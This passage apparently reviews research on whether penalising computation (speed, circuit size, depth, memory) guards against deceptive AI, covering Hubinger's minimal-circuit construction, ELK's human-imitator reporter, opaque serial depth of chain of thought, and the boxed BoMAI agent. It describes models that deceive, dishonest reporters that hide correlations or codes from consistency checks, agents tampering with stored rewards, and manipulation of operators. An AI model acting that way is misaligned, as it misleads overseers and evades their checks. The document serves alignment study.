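Another reader argued that a capable planner would infer the intended goal with almost no extra computation, which would remove the honest program's advantage in speed. The author answered that an honest program could also infer the goal, and that a program designed to work out what is wanted and do it is still simpler than one with an added ulterior motive. The author also states at the outset that the defence concerns only which finished model a training process favours, so it doesn't rule out a model that picks up a bad goal early in training and later protects it by deception.

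### Carlsmith's estimate of the extra reasoning

Carlsmith separates three kinds of extra work that a deceptive model might do. The model has to decide to perform well for ulterior reasons and check for opportunities to escape. It may also sabotage its overseers' work in the meantime, which requires it to avoid getting caught. Carlsmith thinks the decision is probably easy, but the checks could be demanding if the overseers keep setting traps. Sabotage would add much more work, though a deceptive model could do without it.

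Carlsmith imagines a network that performs at most 10,000 steps in sequence on each input. If deciding whether to deceive takes at least 10 steps, and useful work can't begin until the decision is made, the decision alone uses about 0.1% of the computation. A deceptive model might save parameters by having a simpler goal, but Carlsmith estimates that representing a concept such as honesty takes at most a millionth (0.0001%) of the parameters of a trillion-parameter model. He concludes that the extra time probably outweighs the saving in parameters.

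This comparison gives 1% of the steps roughly the same weight as 1% of the parameters. S_Kt reverses the ranking. A 0.1% increase in running time adds about 0.0014 bits, while a millionth of a trillion parameters is a million parameters, or a million bits even if each holds only one bit. At that upper estimate, S_Kt would strongly favour the deceptive model.

Carlsmith calls the calculation "very initial and hazy". It may not apply if a model can scheme in parallel with its useful work or remember its decision. Both percentages are also so small that random variation in training, such as stopping a little earlier, could outweigh them.

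### Christiano's question about minimal circuits

The arguments so far depend on knowing roughly what the competing programs look like. In *Open question* (2018), Paul Christiano asked more generally whether the smallest Boolean circuit that solves a problem can be a "daemon", meaning an optimiser that solves the problem only because doing so serves its own goals.

Christiano suspected that the smallest circuit that predicts well would not be deceptive. If a circuit contains complex reasoning about whether to predict well, we could delete the reasoning and wire in the answer "yes". The new circuit would be smaller and could never decide to predict badly. It is hard to prove that this always works, because cryptographic methods could scramble a circuit so thoroughly that no efficient procedure could find the part to delete. That rules out most proofs that construct the smaller circuit, though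 a proof could still show that one exists without constructing it.

In one possible counterexample, the optimiser comes from the task itself. Suppose a circuit has to predict what a person would say after thinking about a question for n minutes, for any n up to 60. One circuit simulates all 60 minutes and uses extra gates to select the answer at minute n. A smaller circuit leaves out the selection and always gives the answer at minute 60. If the person resolves never to change an answer after minute n on any question that might appear in training, the smaller circuit predicts those answers perfectly. On other questions, the person could use the extra minutes to mislead whoever relies on the prediction.

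### Hubinger's construction

In a 2019 answer to Christiano, Hubinger argued that the smallest circuit might itself search for a good program, and that this search might find a deceptive one. This argument doesn't require an adversary in the task.

Hubinger represents a task T as a Markov decision process, with states, the actions available in them, a distribution over starting states, rules for moving between states, and rewards. A policy π chooses an action in each state, and V_T(π) is its expected total reward. The test C(π, x) is true if π behaves deceptively in state x, and a policy counts as deceptive if the test is true in at least one state.

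The argument makes two assumptions about some set of tasks:

- The smallest circuit whose average reward over the set is at least B works by searching for a good policy and then running it. Hubinger calls this circuit π_learn.
- On one task in the set, T_bad, the search finds and runs a deceptive policy.

The tasks might be of the form "classify this image using these training examples", for which people already use machine learning.

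Hubinger then combines all the tasks into a single task, T*. Its states are the states of every original task, kept separate so that none overlap. An episode begins by choosing one of the original tasks at random, with equal probability, and then a starting state from that task. From there, the actions, movements and rewards are the same as before, and the episode never crosses into another task. If there are N tasks, the expected reward of any policy on T* is therefore its average over the original set:

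V_T*(π) = (1/N) · Σ V_T(π), summed over every task T in the set.

A policy reaches B on T* exactly when its average over the original tasks reaches B. The smallest circuit that reaches B on T* is therefore π_learn, the smallest circuit whose average over the original tasks reaches B. Since T* includes the states of T_bad, π_learn is deceptive in at least one state of T*. T* is thus a single task whose smallest adequate circuit is deceptive.

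A commenter on the post pointed out that the proof never uses the meaning of "deceptive", so C could be any property. The proof also doesn't use the assumption that the circuit searches. It requires only a set of tasks whose smallest circuit has the property somewhere. The converse is trivial because a single task is a set with one member, so the two statements are equivalent. Hubinger agreed that the result was more general and replied that the discussion of search was meant to make the assumptions plausible.

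The construction also works with measures other than gate count. The same policies reach B in both settings, so under any measure that gives each policy one number, the same policy has the lowest value in both. Circuit depth, maximum steps and memory are all such measures. Average steps is another, if both averages give every original task equal weight. A different measure can therefore change the conclusion only by making one of the assumptions false.

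The first assumption drew the most criticism. One commenter asked why the fastest program would search for a policy when it could contain the right one. Hubinger answered that stored answers take more room as the number of problems grows, while a learning algorithm stays the same size, although this matters more when cost is counted in gates rather than steps. For example, to find the minimum of an arbitrary convex function (one shaped like a bowl), Hubinger thought following the slope downhill would probably beat a huge table of answers. The commenter still expected good heuristics for each kind of problem to beat a general search.

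*Should we rely on the speed prior for safety?* (Carauleanu, 2021) describes another way the problem might be avoided. If training penalises the running time of the whole model, the penalty also covers the program that the model finds and runs, so training might adjust the model's search to find faster programs. Whether it would do so depends on that program's share of the total running time.

### Why a fast search can settle for a slow program

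Suppose a search considers n candidate programs. For each one it spends m steps proposing the candidate, f steps running it and l steps scoring the result. It then runs the winner, which takes f* steps. The total is

n(m + f + l) + f*.

Suppose m + f + l is 120 steps for each candidate. If the 1,000th candidate is good enough and runs in 100 steps, the total is 120,100. If the search continues to the 2,000th candidate, which runs in 50 steps, the total is 240,050. A penalty on total running time therefore favours stopping at the slower program. Continuing would reduce the total only if the model could keep the faster program and use it more than 2,400 times, since each use saves 50 steps. Memory would therefore strengthen the speed argument here, although it weakens it elsewhere.

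Fast searches also tend to reach simple programs first, because they are the easiest to specify. A penalty on running time could therefore produce a fast outer search that tends to find short programs, which Hubinger expects to be deceptive. *Musings on the Speed Prior* notes that other penalties may have the same problem, since even the simplest search algorithm might not search for the simplest program.

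### Attempts to pass the penalty on to the inner search

Researchers call this the forwarding problem. An ideal solution would be a prior that most favours a search algorithm that uses the same prior.

One attempt was limited to searches that "dovetail", which means starting new programs one after another while continuing to run all the earlier ones. Such a search favours programs that are both short and fast, and the balance depends on the ratio of programs added to steps run in each round. The aim was to find a ratio that favoured a search with the same ratio. But the number of bits needed to write down a ratio changes erratically as the ratio varies. For example, 50:100 reduces to 1:2, while 50:99 doesn't reduce. A slight change in the outer prior can therefore make it favour a very different search, and no stable ratio was found.

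Another approach changes the cost measure by requiring circuits to be trees, in which the output of each gate goes to only one place. Subtasks then can't share gates, so using a smaller part for one subtask makes the whole circuit smaller. The smallest circuit should therefore have a minimal part for every subtask. This argument is only informal, and the restriction can make circuits much larger. In a chain of 30 gates where each gate sends its output to both inputs of the next, removing the sharing requires over a billion gates. Developers could instead let circuits share gates but base the penalty on the size of the equivalent tree. They wouldn't have to build the tree, but the penalty would still discourage reusing results.

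A third proposal gives the model a tool for testing programs. The tool runs a candidate on a fixed training set and returns its total error, but only a fraction of the steps it uses count toward the penalty. If that fraction is small enough, the final program's running time should make up more of the total. Some of the steps must count, because otherwise a model could submit another search program and run it without penalty. Reducing the fraction may still not be enough. In the example above, suppose 20 of the 120 steps per candidate go to proposing it. Even if no testing steps count, stopping at the 1,000th candidate takes 20,100 steps and continuing to the 2,000th takes 40,050.

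The most direct proposal makes the inner search visible. One output indicates whether the model will answer directly or hand over to another program, and a second contains the answer or the program. The penalty applies only to the last program in the chain, which gives the answer. But if the model sees the question before writing the next program, it can do unlimited computation without penalty and then submit a program that just prints the answer. If it doesn't see the question, it has little basis for choosing a suitable program. A small penalty on the earlier programs would limit this unpenalized computation, but those programs might then exclude the fastest final programs from their search.

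## Counting gates, depth or wire length in circuits

A circuit has no step count of its own, so a penalty on its computation has to measure something else. It could use the number of gates, the depth, or the time signals take to travel along the wires, which gate count and depth both leave out. The choice of measure can change which circuit has the lowest penalty for a given task.

### A lookup table against an algorithm

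Suppose a circuit has to compute one output bit from 30 input bits. A lookup table stores the answer for each of the 2^30 possible inputs, about a billion entries. The first input bit selects one entry from every neighbouring pair, the second selects one from every pair that remains, and so on until a single entry is left. If each selector counts as one gate, the table needs about a billion gates but has a depth of only 30.

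A circuit for the same task might have 10,000 gates, a depth of 200, and wires that are each about as long as a gate is wide.

If a signal travels one gate width in the time a gate takes to operate, we can measure delay in units of that time. A billion gates fill a cube 2^10 (1,024) gates wide, so signals from the far entries travel about that many gate widths to the output. Adding the 30 gates along the way gives the table a delay of about 1,050 units. The algorithm's longest path has 200 gates and about 200 gate widths of wire, which gives a delay of about 400 units.

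| What the penalty counts | Lookup table | Algorithm | Favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gates | about 1 billion | 10,000 | algorithm |
| Depth | 30 | 200 | table |
| Signal delay | about 1,050 | about 400 | algorithm |

A prior that halves a circuit's weight for every unit of depth gives the table 2^170 times the algorithm's weight. Halving the weight for every unit of delay instead gives the algorithm about 2^650 times the table's weight. The result for delay depends on the layout, because the algorithm's delay would exceed the table's if its wires averaged more than about 4.3 gate widths in length.

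The choice of measure also affects how a circuit behaves on new inputs. Training data rarely cover all billion cases, and the table's entries for the missing cases can take any values without changing its depth or its fit to the data. A penalty on depth therefore gives no reason to expect correct answers in those cases. A penalty on gates is more restrictive. In 1949, Claude Shannon showed that most functions of n input bits need on the order of 2^n/n gates, a result that *On the Incompressibility of Truth With Application to Circuit Complexity* (2025) rederives from information theory. For 30 bits, that is roughly 36 million gates, so circuits with 10,000 gates can compute only a tiny fraction of the possible functions.

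### Shallow functions and long wires

Hubinger's warning about lookup tables in *Musings on the Speed Prior* covers both circuit depth and running time on a Turing machine. A commenter agreed about Turing machines but not about depth, because a table's depth equals the number of input bits and some functions need much less. The commenter's example was a function that returns the last bit of its input, which needs the same small depth however long the input is. A tree of 29 two-input XOR gates with a depth of 5 can test whether the number of ones among 30 bits is odd, using fewer gates and less depth than a lookup table.

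Hubinger replied that the argument assumes the intended function is too deep to beat the table, and called this a very mild assumption for realistic tasks. The commenter answered that a brain, or any realistic agent, receives data about as fast as it can process it, which would leave little computation for each piece.

A lookup table can compute any function, so a penalty on depth alone never favours a circuit deeper than the table. In the example, this penalty would rule out every algorithm that needs more than 30 gates in sequence.

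The commenter proposed a different prior that favours whichever algorithm would finish first under some chosen model of physics. In a simple version, gates and wires occupy three-dimensional space without overlapping, and a wire's delay and volume are both proportional to its length. Large tables then lose their advantage, because a signal has to cross them. The commenter added that heat might prevent such dense packing, since it escapes only through the surface. If the billion gates had to lie flat, the table would be 2^15 gates wide, and its delay would rise to about 33,000 units.

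Hubinger thought this was basically a circuit-size prior. The commenter agreed that the two are correlated but listed several differences. Circuit size ignores the space wires take up and the difficulty of routing them around each other. It favours one complicated circuit over two simple ones that have one more gate in total, even though the simple ones may have shorter wires. It also favours a circuit ten times as deep as another if the deeper one has a single gate fewer. The commenter expected a penalty on delay to be better at breaking problems into parts, but had not tested this.

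The earlier example supports the commenter's distinction. If the algorithm kept its 10,000 gates but had a depth of 2,000, its delay would be about 4,000 units. The table would then have the shorter delay, despite having about 100,000 times as many gates.

### Circuit size as a probability distribution

Hubinger suggests circuit size as the best way to avoid tuning a balance between program length and running time. Gate counts can define a prior without a separate term for simplicity. In *A Circuit Complexity Formulation of Algorithmic Information Theory*, Wyeth and Sturtivant (2023) consider a prior in which a size of g gates has probability 2^(−(g+1)) and all circuits of that size are equally likely. They can be equally likely because only finitely many circuits have g gates and a given number of inputs.

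Running time alone can't define a prior in this way, because a program can contain any number of instructions that never run. In a circuit, every extra gate adds to the size, even if it does nothing useful.

The number of gates acts as a kind of description length. Describing a gate requires specifying where its two inputs come from, and a larger circuit has more possible sources. Wyeth and Sturtivant's bounds on the number of circuits imply that picking out one circuit with 10,000 gates and 30 inputs takes between about 119,000 and 237,000 bits, or 12 to 24 bits per gate. A prior that gave each circuit with g gates the weight 2^(−g) would fail, because the number of such circuits grows faster than 2^g and the total weight would be infinite.

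Weights that add up to one form a probability distribution, but they need not favour the right circuits. Circuit size still sets a rate for trading program length against running time, although nobody has to choose it explicitly. A program that repeats a 100-gate operation 1,000 times becomes a circuit of about 100,000 gates, as if every repetition were new code. Under S_Kt, the same repetition adds only about 10 bits to the penalty. Hubinger sees no clear reason why the rate implied by circuit size should be right for preventing deception, but no strong reason why it should be wrong. Wyeth and Sturtivant also leave open the probability of each circuit size, and do not show that the prior makes the same predictions for every choice.

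There is a proven limit on one kind of error for a predictor that reads a string one bit at a time and always uses the smallest circuit that reproduces the bits so far. If every circuit of that size gets the next bit wrong, the smallest adequate circuit has to grow by at least one gate. When 10,000 gates are enough to reproduce a billion-entry table of bits, this can happen at most 10,000 times. The limit doesn't cover bits on which equally small circuits disagree. A similar argument for depth would allow only about 30 such errors, but it would probably be of little use, because equally shallow circuits could disagree about most of the bits.

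Finding the smallest circuit is hard when the data specify only some of a function's outputs, assuming that certain logic problems take exponential time. Rahul Ilango showed this in 2020, according to Carmosino, Dang and Jackman in *Simple Circuit Extensions for XOR in PTIME*. Training data usually specify only some outputs, so developers could apply the prior only approximately.

### The direct translator and the human imitator

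Computation penalties might also help with eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report facts that it uses but does not show. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, illustrate the problem with an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. A trained model, the predictor, forecasts what a camera will show after each possible plan, and the AI carries out a plan whose forecast looks good to people. Some plans might involve tampering with the camera so that the diamond seems safe after a thief has taken it.

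To forecast the picture correctly, the predictor has to take the tampering into account. Developers therefore add a second component, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. They can train it only on cases in which people know the answer. Two kinds of reporter would do equally well in this training:

- The direct translator finds the variables in the predictor's model that correspond to what people are asking about, and reports their values.
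- The human imitator works out what a person would believe after watching the predicted video, and reports that belief.

If a thief takes the diamond and people can't detect the tampering, the translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the imitator answers that it is safe. The developers want the translator, but it scores no better than the imitator in training.

Christiano and colleagues represent both the predictor's knowledge and the person's as Bayes nets, which are networks of variables with probabilities for how each depends on others. The imitator has to do inference in the person's whole network to answer even one question. The translator might need to look up only a few values, so a penalty on computation seems to favour the translator.

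However, the translator's work can grow with the predictor. If the predictor has 10^13 variables, answering a question might require combining a great many of them. If the imitator could do perfect inference in the person's network, its work would stay the same, so it would be faster than the translator when the predictor is large enough.

Perfect inference is unrealistic because some problems in the world are too hard to solve exactly. An imitator's answers might keep improving as it spent more time on them, while the translator could reuse inference the predictor had already done. The amount of computation this avoids might grow with the predictor, giving the translator a lasting advantage over the imitator.

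The advantage still depends on the training questions. An encrypted message, for instance, might be too hard for both reporters, and then it would not help distinguish them. Developers would need questions that are hard for the imitator but easier for the translator. They would also need switching to translation to save the imitator at least as much time as any other change. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that a clever dataset would meet these conditions, and they considered the approach more hopeful than the strategies they had examined earlier.

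### A case in which the imitator is smaller and faster

Their most detailed example uses Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to fixed rules. The predictor tracks individual cells. People see only the total number of live cells in each large block and think in terms of objects that move and collide.

To find an object, the translator has to compare part of the grid with the object's full pattern, cell by cell, so its description length and computation both grow in proportion to the number of cells in the pattern. Christiano and colleagues assume that the imitator's description length and computation grow more slowly, because people's observations become coarser as objects get larger. If the objects are large enough, the imitator is then both shorter and faster than the translator.

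A circuit can compare all the cells of a million-cell pattern at once and combine the results in a tree, which takes over a million gates but a depth of only about 21. A penalty on depth would therefore barely penalise the translator's extra work, but it could also favour a reporter that memorises its training answers in a table.

Another option is to count both a reporter's own computation and the part of the predictor's computation it relies on. The translator could then stop as soon as the predictor had inferred that a thief took the diamond. The imitator would usually need the predicted video, because a clue later in the video might reveal the theft to people.

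Christiano and colleagues found a counterexample to this as well. Suppose a thief first tampers with the camera and will take the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the tampering has succeeded, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but it is not yet certain that the thief will take it. A reporter that stops as soon as it can settle either question will answer "safe" and save computation.

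### Hubinger's objection about description length

*Musings on the Speed Prior* accepts that some penalty might favour the translator but doubts that anyone can identify the right one. The penalty also has to cover length, to prevent memorisation. The translator can be much longer than the imitator, in which case the time it saves must outweigh the extra length. The translator must also have a lower total penalty than every other possible reporter.

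Under S_Kt, even a trillion-fold speedup would offset only about 40 extra bits of code in the translator. Saved computation counts for far more under circuit size, where removing a million gates from a reporter lowers its total by a million. The objection remains, though, because in the Game of Life example the translator needs more gates than the imitator.

### Adding a consistency requirement

The consistent circuit prior, proposed in 2022, gives weight only to reporters that answer the training questions correctly and pass checks across different questions and inputs. Among these reporters, it gives more weight to those with smaller circuits.

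Christiano and colleagues give an example of such a check. Suppose the vault's AI normally has a 1% chance of stopping a thief and a 1% chance of tampering with the camera so that the diamond looks safe. One innocent-looking action, such as repeatedly reading a certain memory location, raises the chance of tampering to 49%, but people don't know this. When the AI takes this action, the diamond looks safe about half the time.

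The imitator reports each of these cases as either tampering or a successful defence, since a person has no reason to assume both. So it reports tampering in about 25% of all cases and a successful defence in another 25%, but both in only 0.5%. If the two events were independent, they would occur together in about 6% of cases. The translator reports tampering in 49% of cases, a successful defence in 1%, and both in about 0.5%, which is about what independence would give. People could penalise the imitator's suspicious negative correlation without knowing how the tampering works.

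A dishonest reporter could search for such correlations and adjust its answers to hide them. Most of this work depends on the person's model, but the reporter must also find where that model is wrong. Running the full predictor repeatedly would take a lot of computation, but a model only twice as large as the person's might reveal the same mistakes. If the predictor is a trillion times as large as the person's model, the reporter could run the smaller model many times and still use less computation than the translator.

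A reporter could cheat more simply by imitating people on the questions they can answer and inventing a consistent world for everything else. The prior would favour the simplest or fastest consistent world over the real one. The prior's proposers, who describe this strategy, still thought the requirement could only help, because the invented world adds gates to the imitator and none to the translator.

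### Rewarding a reporter for using the predictor

The same proposal adds a term based on how much a reporter reveals about the predictor. The term is roughly the number of gates in the predictor minus the number in the smallest predictor with which the reporter would still answer correctly. The translator works only with a predictor that represents the world in a particular way, while the imitator needs much less, perhaps only the part that models people. The figures below are for a hypothetical predictor with a million gates, of which 100,000 model people.

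| | Translator | Imitator |
|---|---|---|
| Gates in the reporter | 1,100,000 | 300,000 |
| Gates in the smallest predictor that works | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Gates of the predictor left unexplained | 0 | 900,000 |
| Total penalty | 1,100,000 | 1,200,000 |

The imitator's circuit is 800,000 gates smaller than the translator's, but the translator's total is 100,000 bits lower if each gate counts as one bit, which is only an approximation.

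An imitator could compare the predictor with a stored copy and give nonsense answers if they differ. This does not lower its total if it checks gates one by one, because each check adds at least one gate to the reporter and makes the smallest workable predictor only one gate larger. A test that verified many gates at once could help the imitator, and the proposers could not prove that no such test exists.

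The new term also fails if the predictor is small compared with the translator. In the example, a translator with more than 1.2 million gates would lose. The proposers thought this less likely with circuit size than with description length. A short program can state the rules of the Game of Life once, but a circuit has to repeat them for every cell it simulates.

### Later proposals and depth between readable outputs

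In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, where Christiano and colleagues worked, held a contest for solutions to the problem. According to its *ELK prize results*, it received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes. Many proposals failed in cases where the imitator is much simpler and faster than the translator. For example, one idea was to reward reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state. But an imitator could use that state as a source of random numbers to choose among the worlds a person would consider possible, and might still need less computation than the translator.

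Some entries made cheating harder. If a reporter has to give useful information to a second AI, it can hide a code in its answers, but consistency checks may greatly increase the computation this takes. A reporter might also have to read a compressed version of the predictor's state, without the details that would reveal what people will believe. The simplest way to cheat would then be to list every possible world, which may be infeasible. The Center still thought that some worlds might allow a method that needs less computation.

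*getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* suggests applying these measures in training by penalising a network's total size, its average number of activations per task or an estimate of its depth as a circuit.

Depth is also used to measure how much reasoning a language model can do without writing it down. Many language models write out their reasoning as text, which people can monitor. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, measure the length of the longest chain of operations between one readable output and the next, in the shallowest circuit that computes the same function. To exclude giant lookup tables, they limit the circuit's size to a polynomial in the number of parameters. Finding the shallowest circuit is usually intractable, so they calculate upper bounds on the depth. For the four Gemma 3 models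 they examined, these range from 4,490 for the smallest to 11,662 for the largest.

A single network has no rate of growth, so a polynomial limit barely constrains it. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) replaces the polynomial limit with a fixed limit of 10^26 gates. Each gate can compute any function of two 32-bit values, so one gate could contain the entire 30-bit table from the earlier example. The limit still excludes arbitrary tables for inputs of a few hundred bits.

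For a standard language model with L layers, a width of d and a text of S tokens (words or parts of words), Sheffield and colleagues estimate the depth as

L · (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17), with both logarithms rounded up.

Circuit depth depends on the logarithms of a model's width and number of tokens because a circuit can add numbers in pairs, halving how many remain each round. A model with 60 layers and a width of 4,096, processing 131,072 tokens, has a depth of 4,920. Doubling the width roughly quadruples the number of parameters but adds only 240 to the depth. If a model passed unreadable internal states from one step to the next instead of text, 1,000 steps would multiply its depth by 1,000.

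Depth can also be high when a model does very little computation. Sheffield and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model, has an unusually high depth per layer because it performs some long sequences of very small operations. They regard this as a flaw in their definition.

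## Charging for memory in a boxed agent

BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence) is a theoretical design for an AI agent that has no reason to seek power in the outside world. Its prior penalises memory, whereas the earlier proposals penalised time or gates. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, proved that the agent eventually becomes safe in this sense if harmful models of the world need more memory than an accurate harmless one. Their 2021 paper, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, extended the work and changed how the design counts memory.

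### A learner in a sealed room

BoMAI is a reinforcement learner, so it learns to choose actions that bring high reward. It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step it prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. These steps form episodes of a fixed length. If the operator opens the door, the episode ends and any remaining steps earn no reward.

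A powerful reinforcement learner would normally have a reason to take control of whatever delivers its reward, and of anyone who might interfere. BoMAI maximises only the current episode's reward, and it can't affect the outside world until the door to the room opens. By then the operator has given all the rewards for that episode, so power outside the room would come too late to increase them.

BoMAI has to learn these facts. It considers a huge set of world-models, which are programs that predict observations and rewards from its actions. It gives each model a prior weight, updates the weights as data arrive, and plans each episode with the most probable model. In some episodes a human mentor chooses the actions instead, which is more likely when BoMAI expects to learn more from the mentor.

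Cohen and colleagues prove that the mentor's involvement tends to zero and that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. The proof requires a prior that gives some weight to the true environment and to the mentor's true policy, and whose total uncertainty is finite. Many priors meet these conditions, so the agent's long-run competence doesn't depend on penalising memory, though its safety might.

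### Rewards that change after the episode

The computer stores each reward in its memory, so two world-models are possible, one where the reward is the number the operator enters and another where it is the number in memory, which somebody could change later. The two models predict the same data as long as nobody tampers with the memory. But an agent that plans with the second model might persuade the operator to start a process outside the room that eventually overwrites the stored reward with a perfect score.

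A world-model is "benign" if its predicted rewards match some feature of the real world that doesn't depend on outside events caused by the episode's actions. Only the first model is benign. The data can't distinguish the two, so any preference for the first must come from the prior. A penalty on computation might provide that preference, because the second model must also compute what will happen outside the room to predict the reward.

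Even with a benign model, the agent could manipulate the operator inside the room. In the comments on Michael Cohen's forum post *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (2019), Wei Dai warned that the agent might win high rewards by teaching the operator a persuasive but harmful worldview, which could then spread. The agent would have no incentive to spread it, but the definition of "benign" does not rule out its spreading.

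### The first version, with a penalty on time

Cohen's 2019 draft penalised the number of steps a world-model takes per episode, on the assumption that harmful models do some useless computation. To make this more likely, the design included an "amnesia antechamber", which made what happened after an episode depend on whether the operator forgot it. A harmful model would have to simulate some of the aftermath early, and part of that work would be wasted on outcomes that did not happen.

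Paul Christiano found a way around the time penalty. The draft penalised a world-model's running time and the description length of its code, but not the time needed to generate that code. Christiano supposed that the intended model of physics takes at least 10^15 steps per episode. If every step multiplies the model's weight by 0.999, the penalty is about 1.4 trillion bits. A rival world-model could avoid most of this penalty by running the same physics in advance and storing its predictions for the first N episodes in a lookup table, which requires only the few extra bits of code needed to specify N. The penalty would start to matter only when N was larger than any number a trillion-bit program can compute. Cohen accepted the objection and changed the prior to count a world-model's internal states instead of its description length.

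Another commenter argued that simulating the future could also help a harmless model. The operator's rewards depend on the operator's thoughts, and simulating what the operator would do after leaving might be a good way to predict those thoughts. A harmful model could then reuse this simulation, so it need not be slower. Cohen replied that the argument requires only that some of the harmful model's extra work be wasted. The commenter answered that this might not be true in every possible world, since one possible future could contain all the details of another. David Krueger added that people imagine the future when making decisions, so a model of the operator might already contain a rough simulation of it.

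The strength of the penalty was also a problem. A very steep penalty favours fast, useless models, such as one that treats every observation as random. A milder penalty might admit a model containing an intelligent being with its own goals, who could predict well for a while and then mislead the agent. Wei Dai saw no safe way to find a middle setting by trial and error. Cohen suggested keeping the penalty steep but excluding world-models that use fewer than a minimum number of steps, then gradually raising the minimum until the agent reached human-level performance.

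### One bounded tape and one unbounded tape

The published version drops the antechamber and the assumption about useless computation, and penalises memory during an episode. Each world-model is a Turing machine with two work tapes, one with a fixed length of ℓ cells and the other unbounded. The machine also has three tapes that it can move along in only one direction. It reads actions from the first and random bits from the second, and writes observations and rewards on the third.

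During an episode, the machine reads actions and writes observations and rewards, but its head on the unbounded tape can't move, so it has to do almost all its work on the ℓ cells of the bounded tape. Between episodes, it can use the unbounded tape freely but can't write any output.

A harmless model can simulate the room on the bounded tape and update the rest of the world after the episode ends. A harmful model's rewards depend on outside events, so it must predict those events before the episode ends. Penalising ℓ should therefore favour models in which the outside world is frozen during each episode.

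In the 2021 version, the memory use of a world-model with S internal states is

Space = ℓ + log₂ S,

and its prior weight is proportional to

β^Space / (S² · N_S),

where β is a number between 0 and 1 and N_S is the number of Turing machines with S states. Dividing by N_S gives machines with the same number of states an equal share, and dividing by S² helps keep the total weight finite.

Suppose a harmful model has fewer states than a harmless one, which gives it a 100-bit advantage from S² · N_S, but it uses 20 more units of Space. If β is 1/2, each extra unit reduces this advantage by one bit, and the harmful model leads by 80 bits. If β is 1/100, each extra unit reduces it by about 6.6 bits, and the harmless model leads by about 33 bits.

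The measure includes log₂ S because a machine can also store information in its internal states, and doubling the number of states is equivalent to adding one cell. Cohen and colleagues originally counted only ℓ. Consider a machine with 1,000 cells and 1,024 states. A second machine can do the same work without a bounded tape if it has a separate state for every combination of the first machine's tape contents, head position and state. The original measure gives the first machine 1,000 and the second 0. The later measure gives them 1,010 and about 1,020. Under the original measure, any harmful model could be rewritten so that it is counted as using no memory, so harmful models could never all use more memory than a harmless one.

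### The assumption and the theorem

The safety result depends on the Space Requirements Assumption. Let μ be a perfectly accurate world-model. A model is ε-accurate if, given how BoMAI actually acts, its probabilities for the whole future differ from the true ones by at most ε. The assumption is that, for small enough ε, every ε-accurate model that is not benign uses more Space than μ. The intuition is that simulating the room and the outside world takes more memory than simulating the room alone.

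The theorem of eventual benignity states that, under this assumption, the probability that BoMAI's chosen model is benign in every episode after some point approaches 1 as β approaches 0. The proof has three steps:

1. Combine all the models that use more Space than μ into a single weighted average. The chance that this average keeps returning to a lead of c to 1 over μ in predicting the data is at most 1/c. If β is small enough, μ starts with a lead of more than c to 1 in prior weight. With a probability of at least 1 − 1/c, BoMAI therefore eventually stops choosing models that use more Space than μ.
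2. By an earlier theorem of Hutter's, the most probable model eventually becomes and remains ε-accurate.
3. If such a model were not benign, it would use more Space than μ by assumption, which contradicts the first step.

The same proof would work if the prior penalised steps per episode in the same way as memory, and if every accurate harmful model took more steps than some perfectly accurate one. The choice of measure matters because this second condition could be true for one measure and false for another.

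A machine can erase memory and reuse it, but every step it takes adds to the total. Suppose a harmless model takes a million steps and uses 1,000 cells, 400 to store the state of the room and 600 for temporary calculations. A harmful model could pause, take another 200,000 steps to work out some outside events in the same 600 cells, and then erase those cells. It would take 20% more steps but use no more cells, although it might need a few more internal states. A penalty on steps would clearly favour the harmless model, while a penalty on memory might barely distinguish the two. The harmful model avoids using extra memory only if it can work out the relevant outside events within 600 cells.

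The change to memory may also revive an objection to the first draft. One commenter described a harmful model that saves computation by ignoring most of the actions it knows the agent won't take. Cohen answered that the draft counted only computation for actions the agent does take. But the length of the bounded tape is fixed in advance, so μ needs enough cells for every possible sequence of actions. A harmful model has to be accurate only for the actions BoMAI takes. If simulating the room after other actions would take much more memory, the harmful model could skip those actions and use the saved cells to simulate the outside world.

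Christiano doubted that the theorem needs such a penalty. He argued that whenever the agent acts on a plan to alter its stored reward, the harmful model and the true one predict different results, and the harmful model loses probability if it is wrong. This can happen only finitely many times, so the agent would eventually stop even without the penalty. Cohen replied that the aim was a proof that did not rely on the agent behaving dangerously first. On this view, the penalty matters most in the early episodes, when a single mistake could be catastrophic. The theorem doesn't limit how long that period lasts.

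### Evidence from ten control tasks

Cohen and colleagues tested a simpler claim, that larger environments require more memory to model. They chose ten tasks from OpenAI Gym, a collection of control tasks with a public leaderboard. For each task, they took the neural network that used the least memory among the agents that scored above the median. They measured environment size by the number of variables that describe the environment's state, and memory by the width of the network's widest hidden layer.

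Memory use generally rose with the size of the environment. The networks for the four smallest environments, with two to six variables, had widths of 8 to 64, while those for the two largest, with 24 variables each, had widths of 400 and 1,600. The relationship is loose, since the widths for the two largest differ by a factor of four, and a task with three variables needed a narrower network than one with two.

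This is weak evidence for the assumption. The networks had to choose good actions, which may take much less memory than predicting everything in the environment, and their designers may have made them wider than necessary. The tasks were also separate environments, whereas the assumption is about a room and a larger world that contains it. Cohen and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and suggest testing with nested environments.

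### Saving memory by recomputing

A penalty on memory alone does not limit time, so a harmful model could recompute results whenever it needed them instead of storing them. Ryan Williams proved in *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space* (2025) that, with recomputation, any computation that takes t steps on a Turing machine with several tapes can be done in memory of order √(t log t), though it may take far longer. A computation of a trillion steps could fill up to a trillion cells on each tape. The square root of t log₂ t is about 6.3 million in this case, so the new computation would need some fixed multiple of 6.3 million cells.

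Neither paper applies this theorem to BoMAI, but doing so suggests that a long simulation of the outside world might need much less working memory than its length implies. The harmless model could save memory in the same way, so the assumption has to hold when the most compact versions of the two are compared.

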